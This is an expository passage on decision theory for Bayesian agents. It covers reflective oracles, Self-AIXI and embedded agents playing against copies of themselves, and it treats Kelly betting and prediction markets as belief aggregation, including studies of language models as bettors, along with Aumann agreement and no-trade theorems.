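Bayesian players may fail to reach equilibrium if they do not know the payoffs. Leike and colleagues give an example in which the matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the mismatcher always shows heads, so the matcher wins two rounds in three. The matcher could win every round by always showing heads, and the mismatcher could win every round by showing the opposite of the matcher's pattern. But neither ever deviates, because each has a dogmatic prior, like the one in the fifth section, and expects ruin if it does. This happens even though each player has a grain of truth and predicts its own rewards correctly.

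Thompson sampling explores enough to avoid this. Wyeth and colleagues let each player sample from all environments that a program with the oracle can produce, so the players don't need to know that they have opponents. The game can be any computable game and need not repeat. For every ε above zero, the probability that a given player's policy is within ε of its best response approaches one.

The proof treats each player separately. The game and the other Thompson samplers together form one of that player's candidate environments, and Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for every environment in that class. The prior weights must sum to one and be computable to any desired precision. The equilibrium concerns only what happens in play, so players may have poor plans for situations that never arise.

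### What limit-computable means

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, and so are the policies that use them. That is, a program can print a series of estimates that converges to the right answer. The estimates may go down as well as up, unlike those in an approximation from below. Each one can serve as a preliminary answer, but in general one cannot tell how close it is.

Leike and colleagues prove this with a search through tables of answers. Each table gives the oracle's probability of saying yes to the first k questions, in multiples of 2^−k. A program can check in finite time whether a table contradicts itself so far. It extends tables that pass the check and backtracks when no extension passes. It revises each entry only a finite number of times, so the tables eventually settle on a reflective oracle. But there are about 10^30 possible tables for just ten questions, and nothing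 indicates when an entry is final.

The result therefore gives no usable algorithm for playing games, but it does show that these agents are less uncomputable than one might expect. A reflective oracle cannot decide whether an arbitrary program will stop, because the randomness in its answers hides the necessary information. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle is limit-computable, whereas nobody has shown this for AIXI itself without allowing it a small error.

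### Sharing one oracle

All these results require every player to consult the same oracle, but there are many reflective oracles. Suppose two players each earn 1 if they both go left or both go right, and nothing otherwise. With one reflective oracle, each player predicts that the other will go left, and with another, each predicts that the other will go right. Unless the players start the game with the same oracle, one may go left and the other right, each certain that the other will make the same choice.

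Learning can correct some mismatches. "Always go right" is a computable policy, so it belongs to the class for every oracle, and the other player can learn to expect it. But any probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle. A player may therefore face an opponent whose behaviour no program using the player's own oracle can reproduce. In that case, the player's beliefs are not guaranteed to contain a grain of truth.

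Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption that is hard to justify for people. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. They also see no convincing reason for a Bayesian to begin with an equilibrium policy. For example, someone who has noticed that an opponent in rock-paper-scissors usually plays rock will play paper. Their theorem explains how equilibrium can emerge from learning, provided the players' beliefs are already compatible in the way a common oracle ensures.

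The assumption is more natural when a single agent uses the oracle to predict both its environment and itself.

### Self-AIXI

In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, an agent that replaces most of AIXI's planning with predictions of its own behaviour. It holds the usual mixture ξ over environments and a second mixture ζ over the policies it might be following. It updates ξ on percepts and ζ on its own actions. In each cycle, it takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will then act as ζ predicts.

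In the example from the second section, with actions A, B and C, two cycles and a weight of 0.6 on hypothesis 1, Self-AIXI's first action depends on what it predicts it will do in the second cycle. If it predicts that it will use what it learns from A, starting with A is worth 1.6, and it starts with A. If it predicts that it will take C whatever happens, starting with A is worth only 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, so it starts with C, which is worth 1.4.

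The agent can improve because each choice is at least as good as the behaviour that ζ predicts. After updating on these choices, the mixture ζ assigns higher probability to similar ones, so the next choice builds on a better prediction. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward under ξ approaches that of the best policy, on average over the histories it produces. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed a similar approximation of AIXI in three environments and equalled it in two others.

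The theorem needs two assumptions that Catt and colleagues left open. First, ζ must give positive weight to Self-AIXI's actual policy. This is the grain of truth problem applied to the agent's own policy instead of an opponent's, and Wyeth and colleagues solve it with a reflective oracle. Second, the agent must be "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that its predictions of its own behavior after an untried action must not be much too pessimistic. In the example, the agent makes this mistake when it expects to take C after a successful A, and it can't correct the mistake if it never tries A.

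Catt and colleagues conjectured that the second condition holds except in exotic cases, but Meulemans and colleagues report that it fails for Solomonoff-style mixtures. They also show that a similar agent does not need this condition if it plans further ahead over time.

### One mixture for actions and percepts

Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself are separate from its beliefs about the world, so it learns nothing about its environment from seeing which actions it takes. A more direct way to treat an agent as part of the world is to have it predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts with a single universal mixture. Wyeth and Hutter study such an agent, which they call joint AIXI, in their paper on embeddedness failures.

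A hypothesis can now gain weight by predicting the agent's actions. Suppose one hypothesis gives each actual action a probability of 0.9 and each actual percept a probability of 0.5, while another gives them 0.5 and 0.8. Before rescaling, each cycle multiplies the first hypothesis's weight by 0.45 and the second's by 0.40. After 20 cycles, the odds have shifted by a factor of about 10 towards the first hypothesis, even though it is worse at predicting percepts.

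Wyeth and Hutter show that this kind of learning can fail even in an environment where each percept repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, none of which a program can generate, the joint mixture never becomes permanently confident of this rule. The failure is possible because joint AIXI, like AIXI, is outside its own hypothesis class, so its theory guarantees nothing about which actions it will take.

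The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI might never pick those actions itself, so the result does not show that it would behave badly. Normalising the mixture, as Solomonoff did, restores learning in every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Whether this also holds in environments that involve chance is an open question.

### Choosing when the opponent may be a copy

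Meulemans and colleagues develop a general theory of agents that hold a mixture over "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. To evaluate an action, such an agent updates its beliefs as if it had taken that action, then calculates the expected reward. If the true universe, including the agent itself, has positive prior weight, the agent's predictions of both its own actions and its percepts become correct.

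If an opponent runs the same program as the agent, the agent's choice is evidence about what the opponent will choose, even though it doesn't cause the opponent's choice. This differs from the first section, where the agent's choice of box was no evidence about where the prize was.

Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above and cares only about the current round. If the opponent is a copy that will make the same choice, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. If the opponent chooses independently, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. The agent therefore cooperates if it assigns probability above 1/2 to the opponent being a copy.

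Meulemans and colleagues follow two identical agents that start without knowing that they are identical. Let α be the prior weight on the opponent being a copy, and let m be the prior probability that a policy would have defected in every round so far against an opponent that did the same. After a run of joint defections, the probability of a copy is

α / (α + (1 − α)m)

With α = 0.2, both agents begin by defecting. Suppose m is 0.5 after one round, 0.3 after two and 0.2 after three. The probability that the other agent is a copy then rises from 0.2 to 0.33, 0.45 and 0.56, so both agents cooperate from the fourth round on. But if m never fell below 0.3, the probability would never pass 0.45, and both would defect forever.

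The outcome therefore depends on the prior. A prior that favours short programs gives considerable weight to copies, because one program is enough to describe two identical agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a prior always links an agent's policy to its environment to some degree. They also prove that using these links improves predictions on average, but the average is over universes drawn from the agent's own prior, so the result cannot show that the prior is right.

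An ordinary mixture agent that models its opponent as choosing independently in each round always defects here. A mixture agent could learn to cooperate if one of its candidate environments copied its current action, but it would then believe that its cooperation caused the opponent's, which is false when the two choose separately. The agents that model themselves learn to cooperate without this false belief, but they have to accept that an action can be worth taking for what it indicates as well as for what it causes. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects, so it recommends defecting even against a perfect copy.

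In repeated games with known payoffs, Meulemans and colleagues prove that self-modelling agents with a grain of truth approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is optimal under its own beliefs and those beliefs nearly match what happens in play. Mutual cooperation between copies can be such an equilibrium, even though it is not a Nash equilibrium of a single round. They use reflective oracles to show that suitable classes of universes exist. They also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that can reason about universes whose agents use the same predictor.

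When the agents do not know the rewards, subjective embedded equilibrium places almost no restriction on how they act. Any set of deterministic policies in any game is such an equilibrium under some beliefs, because the agents never test their beliefs about actions they don't take. Meulemans and colleagues leave it to future work to adapt methods such as Thompson sampling to agents that model themselves.

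## Belief weights as betting wealth

A mixture agent shifts belief towards the candidates that predicted well, much as a betting market shifts money towards the bettors who predicted well. The two processes follow the same equations if the bettors size their stakes by a rule that John Kelly published in 1956.

### The Kelly stake

A share costs m coins and pays 1 coin if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A bettor who believes the event has probability p > m spends a fraction f of their wealth on shares. The bet multiplies their wealth by 1 − f + f/m if the event happens and by 1 − f if it doesn't.

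Over many bets these factors multiply, so long-run growth depends on the average of their logarithms. A Kelly bettor therefore chooses f to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth:

p ln(1 − f + f/m) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

p(1 − m)(1 − f) = (1 − p)(m + f(1 − m))

and solving for f gives the Kelly stake:

f = (p − m) / (1 − m)

A bettor with p below m bets against the event and stakes (m − p)/m of their wealth. At even odds m is 0.5, so a bettor with p = 0.6 stakes 20% of their wealth on the event.

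Substituting the stake into the two factors shows that the bet multiplies wealth by p/m if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't, whichever side the bettor took. Each factor is the probability the bettor gave to the outcome that occurred, divided by the market's price for it.

### The price as a mixture

Suppose everyone in a market is a Kelly bettor. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, assume that the operator takes no fee and that bettors ignore their own effect on the price. Let w(i) be bettor i's share of the total wealth and p(i) that bettor's belief. Bets only move money between bettors, so if the event happens the shares must still add up to one:

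Σ w(i) p(i) / m = 1

It follows that

m = Σ w(i) p(i)

The price m is the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by their shares of the total wealth. If the event happens, bettor i's share changes from w(i) to w(i) p(i)/m, where p(i) is the probability that bettor i gave the event. This is Bayes' rule, with the wealth share in place of the prior weight, the bettor's belief in place of the candidate's prediction, and the price in place of the mixture's prediction.

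If two bettors with beliefs 0.9 and 0.3 each hold half of a total wealth of 1 coin, the price is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The first bettor stakes (0.9 − 0.6)/0.4 = 75% of their wealth, or 0.375 coins. The second stakes (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6 = 50%, or 0.25 coins. The winner collects both stakes.

| | Wealth of the bettor with belief 0.9 | Wealth of the bettor with belief 0.3 | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|
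| Before the bet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| If the event happens | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| If it does not | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.375 |

The last row repeats the weights that candidates A and B had after a pull that paid nothing in the first section's lever example.

The market price adjusts to outcomes even if no bettor changes their beliefs. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth and held fixed beliefs about an event's probability, spread at random between 0 and 1. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, bettors with beliefs near 2/3 were the richest. The distribution of wealth closely matched the posterior of a Bayesian who had started with a uniform prior.

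### How far the price can fall behind the best bettor

Let L be the market's total log loss over all rounds, with the prices as its predictions, and let L(i) be the total for bettor i's beliefs. Multiplying the factors from all the rounds gives bettor i's final wealth:

w(i) × e^(L − L(i))

No bettor can own more than all the money, so this is at most 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L ≤ L(i) + ln(1/w(i))

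This is the dominance inequality expressed in terms of money. Whenever the price predicts worse than a bettor, that bettor gets richer and gains influence over the price. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that the bound holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes.

The bettors' final shares add up to one, so the probability of the whole sequence of outcomes implied by the prices is the weighted average of the probabilities the bettors gave it. A market of Kelly bettors therefore never has a lower total log loss than its best member, though it may predict better than that member in some rounds.

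Many practitioners find the full Kelly stake too risky and bet only a fraction λ of it. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as betting the full stake with the belief

λp + (1 − λ)m

At a price of 0.6, a bettor with a belief of 0.9 who bets half the Kelly stake bets 37.5% of their wealth, the same as a full Kelly bettor with a belief of 0.75. The half-Kelly bettor in effect defers partly to the market. If the fraction λ of the Kelly stake is fixed, the bettor keeps deferring just as much even after a long run of wins, whereas a Bayesian would start to trust their own model more. In a simulated market where everyone used λ = 0.2, the price kept fluctuating and depended more on recent outcomes than on older ones.

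### Staking everything

The analogy covers how the agent's beliefs change, but not how it acts on them. A mixture agent maximises expected reward. If the reward is money, its utility is linear, and the agent believes it has a 0.6 probability of winning a bet at even odds, then each coin it stakes brings an expected profit of 0.2 coins. It therefore stakes all its money, whereas a Kelly bettor with the same belief would stake 20%.

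Over ten such bets, the agent that stakes everything has an expected final wealth of 1.2^10, or about 6.2, times its starting wealth. But it has only a 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, chance of winning every bet and ending with 1,024 times its starting wealth. Otherwise it ends with nothing. The Kelly bettor's expected final wealth is 1.48 times its starting wealth. In a typical run of six wins and four losses, the Kelly bettor ends with 1.22 times its starting wealth and the other agent is bankrupt.

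A market of bettors with linear utility also aggregates beliefs differently. *Condorcet Markets* (Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi, 2023) shows that such bettors stake everything whenever their belief differs from the price, so the price is the share of wealth bet on the event. For example, if five equally rich bettors have beliefs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the price is 0.6 because three of the five believe the event is more likely than that, while their average belief is 0.54. If the first three all had a belief of 0.99, the average would rise but the price would stay at 0.6. As with the weighted vote in the second section, the result doesn't reflect how strongly the members hold their opinions. The losers have nothing left after one round, so they can't influence later prices, however well they would have predicted.

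### Garrabrant's case for proportional stakes

The usual argument for Kelly betting is that, as the number of bets grows, the probability that a Kelly bettor ends up richer than a similar bettor with a different rule approaches one. This gives little reason to use the Kelly rule for a single bet. In 2022, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, offered an argument that covers that case too.

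Garrabrant treats a person facing an uncertain event as managing money for several possible future selves. Suppose someone has 100 dollars and believes a coin will land heads with probability 0.6. If they bet it all on heads, the self who sees tails is left with nothing. Garrabrant suggests that each self should control money in proportion to its probability. The self who sees heads then bets 60 dollars on heads, and the self who sees tails bets 40 dollars on tails. At even odds these bets partly cancel, leaving a net bet of 20 dollars on heads, which is the Kelly stake.

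An advantage of this rule is that bettors can combine into one without changing the total bet. A second bettor also has 100 dollars but gives heads a probability of only 0.1, and so bets 80 dollars on tails. Together, the two bet a net 60 dollars on tails. A third bettor has 200 dollars and thinks the other two are equally likely to be right, so he gives heads a probability of 0.35 and also bets 60 dollars on tails.

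The agreement continues after the coin lands heads. The first two bettors now have 120 and 20 dollars, and the third has 140. By Bayes' rule, the third bettor considers the first six times as likely to be right as the second, so the third bettor's probability of heads rises to about 0.53 and the next bet is 8 dollars on heads. The first two bet 24 dollars on heads and 16 on tails, which is also a net 8 on heads. If all three had staked everything in the first round, the first two bets would have cancelled out, while the third bettor would have put 200 dollars on tails. Under that rule, a bettor who thinks one side even slightly more likely puts all the money on it, so the net bet depends on whether the two beliefs belong to one bettor or to two.

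The agreement depends on fair odds. If a winning bet pays only 95 cents per dollar, the pair bets a net 61.6 dollars on tails, while the third bettor bets 56.3. The amounts match again if the pair can first bet with each other without a fee. Unfair odds also make it wasteful for a person's possible selves to bet against each other. If they did, the person with 100 dollars would end with 117 after heads and 78 after tails. Garrabrant proposes that the selves instead negotiate by Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of their gains, each raised to the power of that self's probability. The result is the Kelly stake for the new odds, 17.9 dollars on heads, which leaves the person with 117 dollars after heads and 82 after tails.

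The main objection to this way of bargaining is that it breaks the independence axiom of expected utility. Suppose utility is linear in money. Staking all 100 dollars on heads leaves the tails-self with nothing, so the weighted product is zero. Staking everything on tails also gives zero, so the two options are equally good. Independence requires them to remain equally good if a fair second coin decides between each option and staking everything on tails. But mixing the heads bet with the tails bet gives each self an expected 100 dollars, so the product is 100, while mixing the tails bet with itself still gives zero.

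The cautious agents in the sixth section also prefer such mixtures, and they have the same trouble sticking to a plan. If the second coin toss selects staking everything on heads, the agent now values that bet at zero and would rather not bet.

The objection does not apply to someone who values money logarithmically. That person maximises ordinary expected utility, satisfies the axiom, and still bets the Kelly stake. The disagreement is about whether an agent should also bargain in this way when its utilities already express everything it cares about. Under expected utility theory it shouldn't, because any aversion to leaving one self with nothing should already be part of the utilities. Garrabrant's rule also needs a zero point for each self's utility, and moving that point can change the choice, whereas adding a constant to all utilities doesn't change what an agent that maximises their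 average would choose.

### Which bettors survive

The price in the two-bettor example is the average of two beliefs, and it can be more accurate than either. Suppose the event happens with probability 0.6 in every round. The opening price is then exactly right, but it becomes less accurate as it moves toward 0.3. This happens because nearly all the wealth ends up with the bettor whose belief is 0.3, just as nearly all the weight ended up on candidate B in the first section.

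The survivor is the bettor whose belief p has the smallest relative entropy from the true probability ρ:

D(ρ, p) = ρ ln(ρ/p) + (1 − ρ) ln((1 − ρ)/(1 − p))

This is 0.31 for the belief of 0.9 and 0.19 for the belief of 0.3. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected logarithmic growth of a Kelly bettor's wealth as D(ρ, m) − D(ρ, p). The bettor's wealth therefore tends to grow if their belief is closer to the truth than the price is.

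In economics, the market selection hypothesis is the idea that markets favour accurate traders. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, study it in an economy where traders also decide how much to consume and save. The markets are complete, so traders can buy a security for every possible event. With logarithmic utility and equal patience, the price is again the wealth-weighted average belief, and wealth shares again follow Bayes' rule.

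Survival in these markets does not depend on logarithmic utility. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index,

ln β − D(ρ, p)

where β is the trader's discount factor. They prove that if a trader's index is below the highest one, that trader's consumption goes to zero. The reason is that in equilibrium, the ratio of two traders' marginal utilities (the value of a little more consumption) depends on the probabilities they gave to what has happened. If the two are equally patient and one predicts worse on average, the ratio of that trader's marginal utility to the other's grows without limit. Total consumption is bounded, so this can only happen if the worse predictor's consumption shrinks to nothing. The argument works for any attitude to risk, as long as marginal utility falls with consumption and is infinite at zero.

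Patience can make up for inaccuracy. Suppose ρ is 0.6 and one trader knows this but has a discount factor of 0.90, while another believes 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.95. Their indices are −0.105 and −0.071. Because the second trader's index is higher, that trader ends up with almost all the wealth, and the price approaches 0.5 rather than the true 0.6.

*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extends the analysis to traders who learn. All else equal, complete markets favour Bayesians whose priors include the truth. Among these, markets favour traders with fewer parameters to estimate, because they make fewer costly errors while learning.

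The result can fail in incomplete markets. If no security pays out on some event, an accurate trader cannot win money from those who misjudge it. Risk attitudes then affect survival, because they influence how much each trader saves. For example, a trader who expects too high a return may save more than a well-informed one and end up richer.

### Attitudes to risk and the speed of updating

Risk attitudes matter in complete markets too, but for how fast wealth moves, not for who survives among a finite number of traders. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, considers traders with a common coefficient of relative risk aversion γ. Logarithmic utility has γ = 1, and a higher γ means more caution. When traders are equally patient, the ratio of trader i's consumption to trader j's is

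starting ratio × (probability i gave to the history / probability j gave to it)^(1/γ)

With γ = 1, this is Bayes' rule. With γ = 2, consumption shares respond to the square root of the likelihood ratio, so the market updates too little, while with γ = 1/2 they respond to its square, so the market updates too much. The next table applies the formula to traders with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.3 who start with equal consumption.

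| γ | Opening price | Shares if the event happens | Shares if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.57 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.02 and 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.125 and 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.63 and 0.37 | 0.27 and 0.73 |

The opening price also moves away from the average belief. Wealth therefore exactly matches posterior weight only for logarithmic utility, although the same trader eventually wins for every γ.

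### When luck decides

Massari shows that accurate traders can lose their share of consumption in a market with a continuum of beliefs. In the example, an urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. In each period someone draws a ball at random, then returns it with another of the same colour. Skilled traders see the urn's contents before each draw, so they know the exact probabilities. Each unskilled trader has a fixed belief about the chance of red, and these beliefs cover every value between 0 and 1. If γ is below 1, the skilled traders' share of consumption goes to zero.

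The urn produces the same sequences, with the same probabilities, as a process that first picks a number between 0 and 1 at random and then uses it as the chance of red in every draw. The unskilled traders' fixed beliefs cover all these possible numbers, so as a group they behave like a mixture with exactly the right prior, even though each trader is wrong about how the urn works. With γ below 1, the traders whose belief matches the number picked gain more than Bayes' rule would give them, and the group outperforms the skilled traders. With γ = 1/2, the ratio of the skilled group's consumption to the unskilled group's falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of draws, or about a thousandfold over a million draws.

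Each unskilled trader has zero probability of holding exactly the right number, but beliefs vary so widely that someone always does. Massari also proves that prices still become accurate if traders with correct beliefs start with a positive share of the market. So a market can predict well without rewarding skill, and a trader's wealth may be poor evidence of how good their method is.

### Logical induction

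Garrabrant and four colleagues used a different kind of market in 2016 to define logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Ordinary Bayesian agents know all the logical consequences of their hypotheses, so they are never uncertain whether some distant digit of pi is a 7. In logical induction, the probability of a statement is the price of a share that pays 1 if the statement is true. Hypotheses are replaced by traders, which are programs that read past prices and decide what to buy and sell within a limited budget. Each day, the method searches for prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Its central guarantee is that no trader that runs in a reasonable time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. As a result, the prices converge, become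 logically consistent in the limit, and reflect patterns long before proofs are available. Unlike a candidate environment, a trader doesn't need to predict everything, and can specialise in one kind of pricing mistake. A computer can run the method, but it is far too slow for practical use.

### Forecasting models as bettors

If wealth behaves like posterior weight, a betting contest can measure how credible a forecasting model is. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) uses such a contest to compare models whose forecasts change as an event unfolds. Each model's forecasts guide a Kelly bettor. The bettors bet against each other, and bet again after every forecast revision, taking into account the bets they already hold.

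In one example, two models forecast a home win at the start of each quarter of a basketball game. The first gives 80%, 50%, 50% and 80%, and the second gives 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. Both give the same four numbers in a different order, so their average scores are equal. But the first model keeps trading at prices that then move against it, so its share of the money falls from 50% to 41%. It loses this share whoever wins, because the models agree by the last quarter and settle their bets then.

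Beuoy then simulated a game in which the first team to reach 100 points wins, as long as it leads by at least two. The simulation compared a correct model with one that had a known fault, 10,000 times for each fault. The table shows how often the correct model did better on each measure.

| Fault in the other model | Final wealth | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Puts a team's chance per point at 0.53 instead of 0.50 | 55.1% | 49.9% |
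| Puts it at 0.50 instead of 0.53 | 76.3% | 80.5% |
| Overreacts to the last ten points | 96.0% | 73.1% |
| Follows a random number | 74.4% | 57.6% |

Betting is particularly good at exposing models that change their forecasts without good reason. It works better over several games, because the models carry their wealth forward. In a wider test of 110 pairings of a correct and an incorrect model, betting was the most accurate measure in 98 pairings after five games, and average scores were more accurate in 11. The advantage comes from having several forecasts of the same event. If two models start with equal wealth and make only one forecast per event, the richer one always has the lower log loss, so betting adds no information. All of Beuoy's simulations included a model that was exactly right, which real contests rarely do.

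Language models do much worse when they bet against real odds. Grady and colleagues had frontier models of early 2026 bet through a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season, aiming to maximise the logarithm of their wealth. The models could study past results and write their own forecasting programs. Averaged over five runs, every model lost money, and the best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%. The odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, so even a bettor as accurate as the odds would have lost about 5% of each stake on average.

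In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) tested several betting rules on 94,453 forecasts by 18 language models on real prediction-market questions. Full Kelly betting lost essentially all the money for four of the five models in their main comparison. For the fifth, it made more than ten times the stake, but with a very large margin of error. A rule that bets in proportion to the difference between forecast and price returned between 7% and 39% for all five models, in a simulation where bets did not move prices. Gu and colleagues attribute Kelly's losses to its sensitivity to badly calibrated probabilities.

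They also give an example in which a forecaster loses money by Kelly betting despite being more accurate than the market. There are three possible outcomes:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Market price | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Forecast | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The forecast is closer to the truth than the market by squared error, but a Kelly bettor who uses it loses 28% of their wealth on average. By the growth formula, Kelly betting rewards low log loss, and the forecast has a higher log loss than the market because it gives the most likely outcome a probability of only 0.04.

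### Wagers that combine language models

A wager can also decide how much influence a model has on a joint prediction. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, ask each language model for a prediction and a wager, then average the predictions using the wagers as weights. A model that wagers w receives

w × (its own score − a benchmark score based on the other models − cw)

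where c is a positive constant that makes large wagers costly. If the model expects to beat the benchmark by A, its expected payment is wA − cw², which is highest at w = A/(2c). A model that expects to do worse than the others wagers nothing and has no influence.

These models maximise expected payment, so they are not Kelly bettors. Without the cost cw², they would make the largest possible wager whenever they expected an advantage. Their wagers also reset with each question, so they don't build up wealth. Luo and colleagues show that a simpler version, in which models report honestly and reinvest what they earn, gives the same predictions as a Bayesian mixture.

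In the experiments, a small added network learned to set each model's wager from the model's internal state and past payments. In one test, four copies of a medical language model answered questions about research papers, but only one copy saw the relevant abstract. Plain averaging was right 71.7% of the time, and wagering was right 87.0% of the time. A central system with access to every copy's internal state reached 87.8%. With eight copies, averaging fell to 67.2%, while wagering was nearly unchanged at 87.1%.

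A second test used forecasting problems in which the relevant evidence often makes a well-informed model less certain. With four copies, weighting by confidence gave predictions further from the correct probabilities than plain averaging, because the uninformed copies were the most confident. Wagering avoided this problem, but it fell behind the central system as the number of copies grew. With twelve copies, the average relative entropy from the correct probabilities was 0.49 for plain averaging, 0.13 for wagering and 0.02 for the central system.

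With four different language models and no private information, the gains were smaller. On medical exam questions, wagering scored 81.2%, compared with 79.8% for the best single model. On a broader test of general knowledge, it scored 86.8%, below the best single model's 87.2%.

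## When parties with different beliefs will bet

Suppose one party gives an event a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.4. If the first pays the second 0.6 coins for a share that pays 1 coin if the event happens, the first expects to gain 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 coins and the second 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. At any price m between 0.4 and 0.8, their expected gains are 0.8 − m and m − 0.4, which add up to 0.4. A bet is agreeable if its payoffs sum to zero and every party expects to gain. Parties who dislike risk will still want to bet if the stakes are small enough. Kelly bettors, for example, would each stake part of their wealth.

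Either party may have second thoughts on seeing that the other is eager to bet. Whether those second thoughts are justified depends on why they disagree. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) gives an example in which two people differ only in their information. Both consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely. Each privately sees one toss, and one lands heads and the other tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are then 2/3 and 1/3. If they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2, so there is no longer a bet that both expect to profit from.

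Suppose both parties have seen the same tosses but started with different priors about the coin's bias. If they already know each other's priors, neither learns anything new from exchanging probabilities, and both still find the bet attractive.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann's theorem has three premises:

1. The two people have the same prior.
2. Each updates it by Bayes' rule on private information.
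3. Their resulting probabilities for some event are common knowledge. This means that both know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

The two probabilities must then be equal, however different the private information was.

The proof uses a list of possible states of the world. Each person's information divides the list into cells, and the person learns only which cell contains the true state. Let S be the smallest set of states that is common knowledge. S consists of whole cells of the first person, and also of whole cells of the second. Because the first person's probability for the event is common knowledge, it must be the same number q₁ in every one of their cells in S. The prior probability of the event within S is an average over those cells, so it is also q₁. The same calculation with the second person's cells gives q₂. Both people started from the same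 prior, so q₁ = q₂.

Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Suppose four states a, b, c and d are equally likely, and the event is "a or d". The first person learns whether the state is in {a, b} or {c, d}, and the second learns whether it is in {a, b, c} or is d. If the true state is a, their probabilities are 1/2 and 1/3, and each knows the other's probability. But the second person does not know that the first knows, because the state could be c, in which case the first could not tell whether the second's probability was 1/3 or 1.

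The two people can reach agreement by announcing their probabilities in turn. When the second person announces 1/3, everyone can rule out d. If the first person then repeats 1/2, everyone can rule out c, because in c the first person's probability would have dropped to 0. The second person then moves to 1/2 as well.

### The no-trade theorem

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, extended this reasoning to trade. They assume the following:

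1. No trader seeks risk for its own sake.
2. Before any private information arrives, the traders have already made every exchange that would benefit some of them and harm none.
3. They agree on how to interpret information. Given the facts that determine payoffs, they all assign the same probabilities to each signal, though they may disagree about the facts themselves.
4. When someone proposes a trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that everyone finds it acceptable.

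It follows that every trader is indifferent between trading and not trading. If all of them strictly dislike risk, no trade takes place.

To see why, suppose that one trader strictly gained. Before the information arrived, the traders could have agreed to make this trade whenever the event that is now common knowledge occurred. Each trader's expected gain from that plan is an average of gains that are never negative, and one trader's is positive. So they would have missed a beneficial exchange, which contradicts the second premise. The first and third premises ensure that the gain does not come merely from side bets on the signals.

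An example from Milgrom and Stokey shows how the reasoning works for individual traders. The first trader wins a dollar from the second if an event happens, and pays a dollar if it doesn't. A signal from 1 to 5 is related to the event as follows:

| Signal | Probability of this signal and the event | Probability of this signal without the event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
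| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The first trader cannot tell a signal of 1 from 2, or 3 from 4, and the second cannot tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. If the signal is 3, the first trader knows only that it is 3 or 4 and gives the event a probability of 2/3. The second knows only that it is 2 or 3 and gives the event a probability of 1/3. Naive traders would therefore both accept a bet on the event.

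Careful traders also consider when the other would accept. The second trader refuses on a signal of 1 because the event is then likely. So if the first trader sees "1 or 2" and the second accepts, the signal must be 2, and the event has probability only 1/4. The first trader should therefore refuse on "1 or 2". By similar reasoning, the second should refuse on "4 or 5". That leaves only signal 3, where the event has probability 1/2 and neither trader expects to gain, so even slight risk aversion prevents the bet.

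Prices can change even when nobody trades, and Milgrom and Stokey show that the change can reveal all of the traders' private information. Real markets have plenty of trade, so at least one premise of their no-trade theorem must often fail. For example, traders may doubt one another's rationality, and even small doubts are enough to make large volumes of trade possible.

### Without a common prior, an agreeable bet exists

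By the agreement theorem, parties with a common prior cannot have common knowledge that they disagree. Stephen Morris and Yossi Feinberg independently proved a converse, and *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet 1998) gives a short proof of it. In a model with finitely many states, the parties have no common prior exactly when some bet gives every party a positive expected gain in every state. It is then always common knowledge that everyone expects to gain from the bet.

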